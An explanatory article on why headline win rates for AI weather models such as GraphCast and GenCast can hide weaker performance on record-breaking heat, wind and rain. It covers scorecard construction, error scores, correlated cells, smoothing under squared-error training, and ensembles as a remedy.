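# How aggregate win rates for AI science models can hide failures on rare extremes

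## What a benchmark win rate reports and what counts as a rare extreme

Researchers use AI to forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and search for new materials. They often announce a new model with a win rate, the share of measures in a standard test on which the model scores better than a rival. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) reported in *GraphCast* that Google DeepMind's weather model of that name beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) later found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the same physics-based forecast had smaller errors than GraphCast and two other AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

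Both results can be true because record-breaking weather makes up a very small part of what the 1,380 measures average over. However, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested newer AI models, which forecast probabilities, and found that they beat their physics-based counterpart on record heat as well.

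### What goes into the models and what comes out

A weather model takes the present state of the atmosphere and predicts a future one. In GraphCast, a state is a grid of 1,038,240 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, with 227 numbers at each point for temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at the surface and at 37 levels above it. GraphCast computes the state six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier. It then uses its output as input for the next step, and a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. A forecast's lead time is how far ahead it predicts.

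Conventional forecasting, or numerical weather prediction, uses a supercomputer to solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. Some processes, such as the rising air in a thundercloud, are too small for the model's grid, so specialists write and tune approximations of them. GraphCast is a neural network with 36.7 million adjustable numbers and no physics equations. Lam and colleagues set those numbers by running the network on 39 years of past weather and gradually reducing the average squared difference between its output and the weather that followed. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, compared with about an hour for the physics-based model.

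This difference in method is the main reason to expect different behaviour on extremes. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies, that physics-based models have coarse grids and systematic biases of their own but are not limited to the range of past data. A learned model has to extrapolate once the weather leaves that range. However, the two methods are not fully separate, because most learned models still start from a physics-based system's estimate of the present atmosphere.

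Some protein models take a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, and return the three-dimensional structure into which it folds. Others take the sequence and a mutation and return a number for the mutation's effect on the protein. Materials models called interatomic potentials take the elements and positions of a set of atoms and return their energy and the force on each atom. Researchers can use the energies to work out whether a compound is stable or would break down into others of lower energy, and some models predict stability directly. In these two fields, the counterpart of a record temperature is a hard case such as a protein with no close relative among the training examples, or atoms squeezed closer together than in any training example.

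### ERA5, HRES and IFS-ENS

Most weather comparisons rely on three products of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF combines old observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft, ships and balloons with a physical model of the atmosphere, which fills the gaps between them. The record begins in 1940, and according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), most current AI weather models learned from it. Evaluators also often treat it as the truth, although it can understate extremes. When Storm Egon approached Dieppe in January 2017, the strongest observed gust was 40.6 metres per second, but ERA5, which has a 31-kilometre grid, shows 32.7. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, compares these figures with 38.7 in ERA6, ERA5's successor. ECMWF expects to publish the first ERA6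 data towards the end of 2027. A forecast that matched ERA5's gust exactly would have zero error when scored against ERA5, but it would be about a fifth lower than the observed gust.

HRES, the "high-resolution forecast", is the physics-based model in both of the comparisons that opened this section. It is deterministic, so each run gives a single forecast, on a grid of about 9 kilometres. In June 2023 ECMWF moved its ensemble to the same grid, which made HRES equivalent to one of the ensemble's members, as ECMWF's *Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run* explains. ECMWF (2026) announced in May that it had removed the duplication. Research papers keep the old name because their test years precede the change.

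IFS-ENS is an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together express probabilities. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes 51 members that run up to 15 days ahead: one unperturbed control and 50 others with small changes to the starting state and the model's physics. If ten of the 51 put tomorrow's temperature above 35 °C, the forecast chance is roughly one in five. An ensemble can still miss an event altogether. Wessel and colleagues show a forecast for London on 19 July 2022, made 84 hours ahead, in which every member was cooler than the observed temperature.

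### Scores, wins and tails

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with accepted answers and an agreed method of scoring, so that different teams can compare results. The rival against which a win counts is the baseline; GraphCast's was HRES. An error score condenses the gap between predictions and truth into one number, and lower is better. The most common in weather is the root mean square error,

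RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ),

where xᵢ is a prediction, yᵢ the true value and n the number of cases. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Three temperature forecasts that are wrong by 1, 1 and 4 degrees have an average error of 2 degrees but an RMSE of about 2.4.

The win rate of model A over baseline B is the fraction of comparisons in which A scores better. In some fields, each comparison is a single test case. In weather forecasting, it is usually one cell of a scorecard, such as temperature at one height forecast three days ahead, and the score in that cell is already an average over the globe and many dates. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that produces ensemble forecasts, had a reported win rate of 97.2% against IFS-ENS over 1,320 cells.

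The tail is the rare, extreme end of the range of outcomes, and evaluators choose where it begins. In a separate test of extreme heat, Lam and colleagues used the hottest 2% of values for each place, time of day and month. Other studies set the threshold at 5%, but Zhang and colleagues consider most events in that range moderate. Their own test uses record-breaking events, which are values beyond everything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. ERA5 goes back to 1940, so a record high by this definition can still be lower than a temperature from the 1940s.

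Very rare extremes have little effect on an average. Zhang and colleagues counted 162,751 heat records over land in 2020. Their data cover 244,450 land cells at two times a day, which gives about 179 million combinations of place and time, so roughly one in 1,100 was a heat record. If a model's squared error were ten times as large on those records as elsewhere, they would raise its mean squared error over all cases by less than 1%.

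Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. A warming climate steadily produces this kind of shift. Lam and colleagues may have seen a mild form of it when they tested versions of GraphCast on the weather of 2021. The version trained on data up to the end of 2020 did better than the one whose data stopped at the end of 2017. They suspect that the newer data captured recent weather trends.

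### Rare, unfamiliar and costly cases

Discussions of extremes often conflate three properties, though an event can have any one of them without the others. An event is rare if it seldom happens at that place and time of year. It is unfamiliar if it is unlike the model's training data, so unfamiliarity depends on the training set as much as on the event. It is high-stakes if a model's error on it would do serious damage.

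All three seem to have coincided in the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America. It broke local temperature records by up to 5 °C, as Tandon (2026) recalls in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, and many people died. Messori and colleagues summarise a case study in which GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, were about as accurate as HRES at the local scale but did worse when the researchers added up errors over the region and the duration of the event. HRES had smaller errors at short lead times, which it did not in ordinary summers, and the researchers took this as a sign that the learned models extrapolated poorly. However, HRES did worse than the learned models on the sharp drop in temperature after the peak.

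The rainstorm that hit Dubai in April 2024 was rare, but weather models had arguably been trained on storms like it. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city, where the highest value in the training data was 33. Five people died, and insured losses came to about $3 billion. GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 millimetres five days ahead. Sun and colleagues found many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere in the training data, with as much rain or more, and they think GraphCast learned from those. They did not retrain the model without these storms, which would be the decisive test. Training on similar storms evidently does not guarantee a good forecast, since FuXi, another learned model with access to the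 same storms, forecast less than 33 millimetres at five days. The same may be true of heat, since a temperature that is new to one town can be common in a similar climate further south.

Unfamiliarity is also hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues count a case as outside the training data when at least one variable exceeds its past local range. That rule is simple and strict, but it would miss an unusual combination of values that are each within range. In the Dubai storm, the low-level wind and the humidity were each high but within their local ranges. Their combination had no precedent there, and it carried an exceptional amount of moisture north. A broader definition counts any case outside the smallest convex region that encloses all the training points, but weather models have so many variables that nearly every new case would qualify.

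The harm a forecast error does depends only loosely on how rare or unfamiliar the conditions are. Because Zhang and colleagues define records month by month, an unusually mild January afternoon can count as a heat record, though it probably harms nobody. An error of one degree near freezing on an ordinary winter night can decide whether a road crew spreads salt. The harm also varies between users of the same forecast. Messori and colleagues describe a study of temperature and wind extremes that compared HRES with AIFS, the learned model that ECMWF now runs alongside its physics-based system. HRES caught more of the events and was worth more to users whose protection is cheap relative to the potential loss. AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was worth more where protection is expensive. A laboratory that screens candidate materials is in a similar position, because its costly errors are among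 the few candidates it decides to make.

A user can infer from a high win rate that a model will do well on the cases that matter most to that user only if the models rank in the same order on those cases as they do on average. A win rate alone gives no evidence that they do. In weather, the answer so far depends on the kind of extreme. Messori and colleagues find broad agreement that learned models mostly do better on temperature extremes and the tracks of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tend to do better on the intensity of the strongest events. They also favour physics-based models on record-breaking events, but only a handful of their 73 studies address such events explicitly.

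The answer can also depend on the scoring method. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; Zhang also led the study of records) compared HRES with three learned models on a single set of forecasts for 2022. HRES tended to come first when the scoring covered only record-breaking events. The learned models generally came first under scores that concentrate on the tail but also penalise false alarms.

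## How a scorecard turns many forecasts into one percentage

When ECMWF revises its forecasting system, it compares the new version with the old one on a scorecard, a chart of coloured cells. Each cell's colour shows which version had the smaller error for one quantity, height and lead time. Lam and colleagues adopted the format in 2022 to compare GraphCast with HRES. They also calculated the percentage of cells that GraphCast won and reported it in the paper's abstract. Google has since used the same kind of percentage to announce two more weather models.

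ECMWF designed its scorecard to compare successive versions of one physics-based model. These versions usually differ in small ways, and a global average is a sensible way to tell whether a change helped. GraphCast and HRES work on different principles, so they can perform similarly on average but very differently in unusual weather.

### From forecast errors to a win rate

One cell in the scorecard covers the temperature two metres above the ground, three days ahead. In the revised version of their paper, Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on weather from 2018, which was not in its training data. They made two forecasts a day, or 730 in all. For each forecast, they subtracted the true temperature from the predicted one at each of the 1,038,240 grid points and squared the difference. This one cell is therefore calculated from about 758 million squared errors for each model, and the whole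 scorecard from about a trillion.

Lam and colleagues scored the two models against different "true" temperatures. GraphCast's came from ERA5. HRES's came from the starting states of later HRES forecasts, because scoring HRES against ERA5 would show an error at the very start of its forecast. They describe the remaining differences between the two datasets as an important caveat.

The next step is to average. The grid points crowd together towards the poles, so each squared error gets a weight in proportion to the area it represents. The score for the cell is

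RMSE = (1/D) Σ_d √( (1/G) Σᵢ aᵢ (xᵢ,d − yᵢ,d)² ),

where D is the number of forecasts, G the number of grid points, aᵢ the area around point i relative to the average, and x and y the predicted and true values.

After this step, nobody can tell where or when the errors occurred. An eight-degree error over a city in a heatwave counts the same as one over an equal area of empty ocean, and oceans cover about 71% of the planet. Lam and colleagues also mapped the errors, and the maps show regional differences that the average hides. In 12-hour forecasts, HRES was better than GraphCast at near-surface temperature close to the poles and over many land areas, and at several near-surface quantities over high ground. GraphCast generally improved in these places at longer lead times.

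The formula also takes the square root for each forecast before averaging, which matters for extremes because it reduces the influence of a single very bad day. This order is the convention in this branch of weather research, but many other fields take the root last. If the mean squared error is 1 on one day and 25 on another, taking the root first gives an average of 3, while taking it last gives about 3.6.

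Each model now has one score in the cell, and the model with the lower score wins it. The cell's colour shows the margin, which is the difference between the two scores divided by the baseline's score. For the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, for example, GraphCast's error was 7% to 14% smaller than HRES's. The win rate leaves out the margin, so a cell won by 1% counts as much as one won by 30%.

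The last step is to divide the number of wins by the number of cells. Every cell counts equally, whether it describes the air people live in or the air far above any aircraft. No step accounts for how much harm an error would cause.

### What GraphCast's 90% consists of

The scorecard has 69 rows. Of these, 65 cover five quantities at 13 heights each: temperature, humidity, the two horizontal components of the wind, and geopotential, which describes how high a given air pressure lies. The other four cover surface quantities: temperature at two metres, the two wind components at ten metres, and air pressure at sea level.

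In the first version of the paper, Lam and colleagues scored each of 69 rows at six-hour intervals over ten days. This gave 40 lead times and 2,760 cells, and GraphCast won 90.0% of the cells. The August 2023 revision used 12-hour intervals, which gave 20 lead times and 1,380 cells, and GraphCast won 90.3%. Lam and colleagues changed the interval to make the comparison fairer, because ERA5 and HRES draw on observations from different time windows. Both include the same three hours of observations from after the moment they describe only once every 12 hours.

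Surface quantities make up 4 of the 69 rows, or 80 of the 1,380 cells (5.8%). Near-surface temperature, the quantity that matters most in a heatwave, has 20 cells. GraphCast also predicts rainfall, but rainfall has no cells because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases.

HRES won most of its cells at the highest levels on the scorecard. Meteorologists label heights by air pressure, and the highest level, 50 hectopascals (hPa), is about 20 kilometres up. GraphCast's rate of statistically significant wins was 89.9% over all 1,380 cells, 96.9% over the 1,280 cells that remain without the 50 hPa level, and 99.7% over the 1,180 that remain without the 100 hPa level as well. GraphCast therefore had at most one significant win among the 100 cells at 50 hPa, and about 63 among the 100 cells at 100 hPa.

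All three percentages describe the same forecasts. A user who cares only about weather near the ground has good reason to prefer the highest one, since errors 20 kilometres up rarely matter to them. The levels at and above 50 hPa had only 0.66% of the total weight in GraphCast's training. This may partly explain why it loses there, but Lam and colleagues say the cause is poorly understood.

With the top two levels removed, GraphCast lacks a significant win in only three or four cells. One of them is near-surface temperature 12 hours ahead, where HRES was slightly but significantly better. Many people would call that one of the most useful cells on the scorecard, but it accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point of the win rate.

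Lam and colleagues calculated the difference between the two models' errors for each of the 730 forecasts, then used a paired t-test at the 5% significance level to check whether the average difference was too large to be due to chance. Weather persists from one forecast to the next, so 730 forecasts contain less information than 730 independent trials would. Correcting for this reduced the effective number of trials to between 16 and 501, with the lowest values mostly at short lead times and at the top of the atmosphere.

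With 1,380 such tests, two equally good models would each get about 35 significant wins by luck. Luck cannot explain GraphCast's lower average error in these cells in 2018, because most of the probabilities that Lam and colleagues list are below one in a billion. But the test compares only average error, so a model can pass it in a cell and still do worse on every heatwave of the year.

### Why neighbouring cells are not independent evidence

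The t-test corrects for the similarity between successive forecasts, but the win rate does not correct for the considerable similarity between cells.

Wind is the clearest case. Forecasters split it into an east–west and a north–south component, and the scorecard counts both. Lam and colleagues found that the errors in the two components had an average correlation of 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They therefore showed only one component in their charts of the main results but kept both in the count. Wind components fill 28 of the 69 rows, so about 40% of the cells come in near-identical pairs.

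Cells at neighbouring heights also depend on each other. A large storm extends through much of the lower atmosphere, so a model that misplaces it will make errors in wind, temperature and pressure at many heights at once. Cells at neighbouring lead times depend on each other too, because GraphCast builds each step on the one before. An error in the five-day forecast is still present, in some form, half a day later.

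Between the two versions of the paper, the number of cells fell by half and the win rate changed by 0.3 percentage points, though the comparison is imperfect because the forecasts also started at different times of day. One forecasting system won almost all of the 100 cells at 50 hPa, and the other won almost all of the cells below 100 hPa. Because the results cluster this way, they are closer to a few dozen separate findings than to 1,380.

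If the cells were independent, the usual formula would give the 90.3% a standard error of only 0.8 percentage points. The true uncertainty must be larger, by an amount that depends on how many cells are effectively repeats. All the cells also come from the same year of weather. This is a minor weakness for average errors, since a year has plenty of ordinary days, but a more serious one for extremes. A year has only a few major heatwaves, and a model may forecast those few well or badly by chance.

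### GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and the choice of baseline

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, compared an ensemble of 50 GenCast forecasts with the 50 perturbed members of IFS-ENS over the year 2019. An ensemble needs a score that judges the whole set of forecasts, and they used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For one place and time it is

CRPS = (1/M) Σₘ |xₘ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σₘ Σₖ |xₘ − xₖ|,

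where M is the number of members, xₘ and xₖ are the values that members m and k predict, and y is the true value. The first term is the members' average distance from the truth. The second gives credit for spread, so that an ensemble does better if its members disagree when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the true temperature is 30 °C. Two members that both predict 28 °C score 2, while members that predict 28 °C and 32 °C score 1. Lower is better. From here on, the procedure is the same as GraphCast's: an average over the globe and the year, then a win or a loss for each cell.

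GenCast's scorecard had 1,320 cells. The model forecasts 15 days in 12-hour steps, so each row has 30 cells, one per lead time, and there are 44 rows. Those 44 rows fit five quantities at eight heights plus four at the surface, so surface quantities would account for about 9% of the cells. Price and colleagues left rainfall out of the main results because they, too, lacked confidence in ERA5's rainfall data.

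GenCast's often-quoted win rate of 97.2% comes from the version published in *Nature*. The revised preprint gives 97.4% overall and 99.8% for lead times beyond 36 hours, which means GenCast won only about three quarters of the cells (roughly 100 of 132) at lead times up to 36 hours. For someone who needs a forecast for tomorrow, that lower rate is more informative than the overall one.

GenCast's higher figure does not show that it is a better model than GraphCast, because the two scorecards use different baselines, scores and heights. The public archive holds the full IFS-ENS ensemble at only eight heights, all in the lower atmosphere, so GenCast's scorecard left out the region where GraphCast had lost most of its cells.

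The same forecasts and baseline can produce different headline percentages, depending on what counts as a win. Price and colleagues also compared the average of GenCast's members with the average of IFS-ENS's members by RMSE. GenCast was as good or better in 96% of cells and significantly better in 82%.

The choice of baseline can matter more than any of this, because a win rate close to 100% can mean that the baseline was weak. Price and colleagues built a second AI ensemble by running GraphCast from slightly altered starting states. GenCast beat the GraphCast ensemble in 99.6% of cells, but the GraphCast ensemble beat IFS-ENS in only 27%.

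Google reports a 99.9% win rate for its later model, WeatherNext 2, against its own earlier model. This is good evidence that the new model is better on average almost everywhere. The figure doesn't measure how either model compares with a physics-based forecast, and it leaves out the size of each win, so the improvement could be large or small.

### A model that wins every cell and fails on extremes

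A model can have a higher win rate than another and still be much worse on extremes. In an invented example, a test has 1,000 cases, of which 10 are extreme. Model A is slightly better on the ordinary cases, and model B is much better on the extreme ones.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on each of the 990 ordinary cases | 1.0 | 1.1 | A |
| Error on each of the 10 extreme cases | 5 | 3 | B |
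| Mean absolute error | 1.04 | 1.119 | A |
| Mean squared error | 1.24 | 1.288 | A |
| Total absolute error if each extreme counts 50 times | 3,490 | 2,589 | B |

Model A wins on both averages, although its errors on the extremes are two thirds larger than Model B's. If every cell of a scorecard followed this pattern, A's win rate would be 100%.

The weight of 50 is arbitrary, and B would win with a much smaller one. On absolute error, B wins once an extreme case counts five times as much as an ordinary one. On squared error, a weight of 1.3 is enough, because squaring already gives large errors extra influence. A user whose losses in a disaster are many times those on a bad ordinary day should prefer B, but could not learn that from the win rate.

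The result is also sensitive to the number of extreme cases. With 13 in the thousand instead of 10, B has the lower mean squared error. If the same happened in every cell, A's win rate would fall from 100% to zero, although neither model had changed. Real scorecards are less uniform, but the example shows that a count of wins can exaggerate small differences as well as hide large ones.

Extremes are one case in a hundred in this example. The heat records of 2020 were rarer, and if extremes were that rare here, model A would win on the averages by a wider margin.

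### The developers' own tests of extremes

Google's researchers used more than scorecards to evaluate their models. In 2022, Lam and colleagues invited meteorologists to help define measures for storm tracking and extreme weather. Their 2023 revision included three such tests, and the GenCast paper went further.

The first GraphCast test covered the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2021. Lam and colleagues used software to find each storm's centre in the forecast, then measured its distance from the position in an international archive of storm tracks. GraphCast's median error was smaller than that of HRES, significantly so from 18 hours to 4.75 days ahead. The sample ranged from 294 storms at one day ahead to 143 at five days. GraphCast was also significantly better on category 5 storms, the most intense, of which there were at most 27.

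Lam and colleagues included only storms that both models predicted, which could have favoured a model that misses difficult storms. They checked, and the two models missed similar numbers of storms. They had adjusted the tracking software for GraphCast using storms from earlier years, while the HRES tracks came from an existing archive. The test measures errors in a storm's position but not its strength, which Messori and colleagues found physics-based models predict better.

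The second test concerned atmospheric rivers, narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the rain on the west coast of the United States. GraphCast's error in predicting water vapour transport was 25% smaller than HRES's at short lead times and 10% smaller at long ones. But this was again an average, taken over a large area of the eastern Pacific and coastal North America and all the cold-season days of 2018, including many without an atmospheric river.

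For heat and cold, Lam and colleagues tested how well each model predicted when the temperature would pass a threshold. They set the thresholds at the most extreme 5%, 2% and 0.5% of values for each place, month and time of day. They plotted precision, the share of forecast extremes that happened, against recall, the share of actual extremes that the model had forecast. GraphCast was generally better five and ten days ahead, and HRES was better 12 hours ahead. The results were broadly similar at all three thresholds.

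Lam and colleagues drew each curve in this test by multiplying the forecast's departure from normal by a range of factors, from 0.8 to 4.5. A model that predicts a heatwave but makes it too mild can therefore still do well, because a larger factor makes up for the shortfall. The test fairly measures whether a model can pick out the right days, but a user who reads the forecast temperature directly does not get the correction. GraphCast is prone to this shortfall because training on average error encourages milder forecasts.

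The thresholds came from 2016 to 2021, and those six years contain about 180 values for a given month and time of day. The top 0.5% is therefore roughly the single highest value in six years. That is rare, but GraphCast's 39 years of training data probably included temperatures as high in most places.

Price and colleagues tested GenCast on more extreme thresholds and more kinds of weather. For heat and strong wind, they used the 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles at each location, which correspond to events that occur about every 25 days, 8 months and 7 years. For cold and low air pressure, they used the equivalent low percentiles. They based the score on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. GenCast was significantly better than IFS-ENS on heat, cold and wind at every threshold, but some of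 its improvements on low pressure were not significant.

Relative economic value measures how much a forecast is worth to someone deciding whether to pay for protection. For heat events that occur about once every seven years, forecast one day ahead, with protection that costs a twentieth of the potential loss, GenCast's value was 1.9 times that of IFS-ENS. These are strong results on events that are rare by most standards, but a seven-year event usually lies well within the range of the 40 years of weather that GenCast trained on, so the test provides little evidence about how well it forecasts unprecedented values.

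Price and colleagues turned each ensemble forecast of tropical cyclones in 2019 into a map of probabilities, based on the share of members that put a storm centre in each one-degree square. If preparation costs a hundredth of the potential loss, GenCast's forecasts were worth 11% more than those of IFS-ENS at one day, 38% more at three days and 106% more at five. The tracking software found 23% more cyclones in the HRES data used to score IFS-ENS than in the ERA5 data used to score GenCast, which could have affected the comparison. Price and colleagues therefore also scored GenCast against the HRES data, which puts it at a disadvantage, and it still did better than IFS-ENS beyond the first day.

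## Why models trained on average error flatten extremes

GraphCast is trained to minimize squared error, and its RMSE scorecard uses the same measure. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. When the outcome is uncertain, these averages contain fewer extremes than the weather itself. A model can therefore win on RMSE and still rarely forecast an extreme, even if it has learned everything it could from its data.

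### The mean and the median of the possible outcomes

Suppose that, given today's information, a storm has a 30% chance of hitting a town in five days with winds of 30 metres per second, and a 70% chance of missing it, in which case the wind will be 10 metres per second. A deterministic model outputs a single wind speed.

| Forecast wind | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
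| 10 (no storm) | 120 | 6 |
| 16 (the mean) | 84 | 8.4 |
| 30 (storm) | 280 | 14 |

A forecast of 16 has the lowest squared error, although the wind will certainly not be 16.

This holds for any distribution. Let Y be the outcome, μ its mean given the information available, and x the forecast. The error x − Y equals (x − μ) − (Y − μ). When we square this and take the average, the cross term vanishes because Y − μ averages zero, which leaves

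E[(x − Y)²] = (x − μ)² + Var(Y).

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) contains a proof along these lines. The variance of the outcome Y does not depend on the forecast x, so the only way to reduce the expected error is to move x towards the mean μ.

For absolute error, the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast slightly increases the error for every outcome below it and reduces the error for every outcome above it, so the average error keeps falling until half the probability lies on each side. In the storm example, the median is 10, and a model trained on absolute error would forecast no storm until the chance of one passed 50%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) takes the general theory of scoring behind this result and the one for squared error, and applies it to extremes. Most of the early AI weather models were trained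 on one of these two errors. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) notes that GraphCast was trained on squared error and Pangu-Weather on absolute error.

### Smooth maps and the double penalty

Several days ahead, a model may be able to predict fairly reliably that a storm will form but locate it only to within a few hundred kilometres. Averaging over all the possible positions gives a broad area of moderately strong wind, which no real weather map would show.

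A sharp forecast that puts a storm slightly out of place can have a larger squared error than a forecast with no storm. If a storm adds 20 metres per second to the wind in one grid cell, a forecast that puts it in the next cell has a squared error of 400 in each of the two cells. A forecast with no storm has that error only in the cell where the storm occurred. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

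Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculated how much a model should weaken its forecasts to minimise squared error. If the outcome has mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecast has mean 0, standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the outcome, then

MSE = s² + 1 − 2sρ,

which is lowest when s = ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast as variable as the real weather has an MSE of 1, no better than forecasting normal conditions every day. Halving every departure from normal reduces the MSE to 0.75. The correlation is still 0.5, so the weaker forecast contains no new information. But if both quantities follow a bell curve, the outcome exceeds two standard deviations about once in 44 cases, and the weakened forecast does so about once in 32,000.

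Small features are usually the hardest to predict, so they lose the most strength. When Subich and colleagues trained a coarse version of GraphCast, the strength of its temperature features about 400 kilometres across closely followed their correlation with the truth, as the formula predicts. In five-day forecasts, a GraphCast version with a 28-kilometre grid had a quarter less energy than the real atmosphere at wavelengths of about 1,250 kilometres. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather lost energy at wavelengths below 500 to 700 kilometres, mostly within the first day. ECMWF's physics-based forecast kept about the same amount of detail at every lead time he examined.

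Real models only roughly match the theoretical mean. Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather with the average of ECMWF's ensemble. Pangu-Weather was too smooth in the first day, and at five days it had more large-scale variation than the ensemble average. In *On the effective resolution of AI weather models*, Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025) argue that an ideal model follows the mean only over the lead times included in its training loss. This would explain the extra variation at five days, because Pangu-Weather's longest training step was 24 hours, so its five-day forecast is a chain of one-day averages. The excess smoothness in the first day is probably due to imperfect learning, because a model also weakens features that are predictable in principle but that it has not learned to predict.

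Some of the AI models' advantage on RMSE comes from smoothing. Selz and colleagues found that smoothing improves squared-error scores most at long lead times. In *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (2026), they suggest a simple way to compare models of different smoothness more fairly. Bonavita and Geer (2026), in *Separating the signal from the noise*, show that the average of an ensemble has a lower error than its individual members but is no better at distinguishing one outcome from another. However, Subich and colleagues point out that Lam and colleagues repeated their comparison with optimally blurred forecasts and found that GraphCast's skill did not come only from smoothing.

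How much a model flattens extremes also depends on the quantity it forecasts. Subich and colleagues compared GraphCast's five-day forecasts with observations from North American weather stations. The forecast winds were too weak throughout the range, but the hottest and coldest temperatures were about as extreme as in the HRES data. They think this is because temperature near the ground depends heavily on elevation, which the model receives as an input. Rain is a harder case. *Investigating the use of terrain-following coordinates in AI-driven precipitation forecasts* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) describes AI rain forecasts as often "blurry". Averaging over the many places a shower could fall produces light rain over a wide area, with no heavy rain anywhere. Smoothing therefore explains weak wind and rain extremes better than it explains errors on record heat.

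### Changing the training loss

The same MSE can also be written as

MSE = (s − 1)² + 2s(1 − ρ).

The first term penalises a forecast for the wrong strength, and the second for the wrong pattern. Because the second term contains s, a model can reduce it by weakening the forecast. Subich and colleagues replaced that s with the larger of the forecast variance and the real variance. The loss is then lowest when the forecast has the real strength, whatever the correlation. They apply this loss separately at each spatial scale, so that a model cannot make up for missing small features by exaggerating large ones.

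Retraining GraphCast briefly with the new loss took about 26 days of GPU time, while training a model of this size from scratch typically takes about a year of GPU time. In tests on 2022 data, the retrained model produced more realistic surface winds and no longer made tropical cyclones too weak compared with the HRES data. It placed the cyclones as accurately as before. The same amount of extra training with ordinary squared error left the forecasts too smooth, so the improvement came from the new loss.

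Subich and colleagues report that the effective resolution improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres, but the two figures measure different things. The old model had lost a quarter of the energy at 1,250 kilometres, while the new one has too much energy below 160 kilometres. Rain forecasts got worse at short lead times, probably because the method is poorly suited to rain, which is patchy and never negative.

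A sharper forecast is still a single guess about where the storm will be. At a correlation of 0.5, its MSE is 1, compared with 0.75 for the smooth forecast, so a scorecard based on RMSE could rank the sharper forecast lower even though it is an improvement.

### Why even an ideal forecast falls short of observed extremes

Even a forecast that makes perfect use of its information will have larger errors when records are broken by larger margins. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in AI models and took it as evidence that the models cannot extrapolate, but the pattern alone does not show this.

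Suppose that outcome = forecast + error, where the forecast and the error are independent, both follow bell curves around zero, and their variances are 0.75 and 0.25. The forecast is ideal because, whatever its value, the outcomes that follow it average exactly that value. Now consider only the days when the outcome was y. The average forecast on those days is

E[forecast | outcome = y] = (0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25)) y = 0.75y.

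On average, the forecast is a quarter below the outcome, so it falls short by 0.25 when the outcome is 1 and by 0.75 when the outcome is 3.

The days with the highest outcomes are mostly days when the outcome exceeded the forecast, because very high forecasts are rare. An outcome of 3 can follow a forecast of 3 with no error, or a forecast of 2.25 with an error of 0.75, and the second combination is about 4.5 times as likely. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket's sales forecasts. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had too high a forecast, because expected sales are always above zero. He recommends grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. In the first example, outcomes average 2.25 on days with a forecast of 2.25.

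The ideal forecast also exceeds 3 only about a fifth as often as the outcome does. So a model can forecast too few extremes, and fall further short the more severe they are, even if nothing caps its forecasts. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for fixed forecast information, the ideal forecast's average shortfall never shrinks as the threshold for an extreme moves further out. Real evaluations combine many places and weather situations, so the shortfall they measure need not follow this pattern.

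However, this argument does not explain why an AI model would do worse than a physics-based one. A perfect physics-based model with the same information would produce one realistic outcome instead of the mean. In the example, its forecast would be the ideal forecast plus a separate random error of variance 0.25. On days when the outcome is 3, its forecast would also average 2.25, but its mean squared error would be 1, compared with 0.75 for the ideal forecast, so the ideal forecast would have the lower error even on extremes.

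Something else must contribute when HRES has smaller errors on records. The AI models may have learned rare cases badly, or HRES may have had better information. HRES may also forecast extremes too often, which helps it when only observed extremes count (the forecaster's dilemma). Biegert and colleagues found some support for this last explanation, since false alarms dominated HRES's scores while misses dominated those of the AI models. The differences came mainly from miscalibration (values that were systematically too high or too low) and much less from the models' ability to tell extremes from other cases.

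### Ensembles as a remedy

In the example above, a forecast of 2.25 leaves a 7% chance that the outcome will exceed 3. A single number cannot express that chance, but a 50-member ensemble can, because about three or four members would be above 3 while the mean stayed at 2.25.

One of the two main ways to train such ensembles is to use CRPS, which rewards spread. In the storm example, an ensemble whose members all predict the mean wind of 16 has an expected CRPS of 8.4. An ensemble with 30% of its members at 30 and the rest at 10 has an expected CRPS of 4.2, the lowest (best) possible score.

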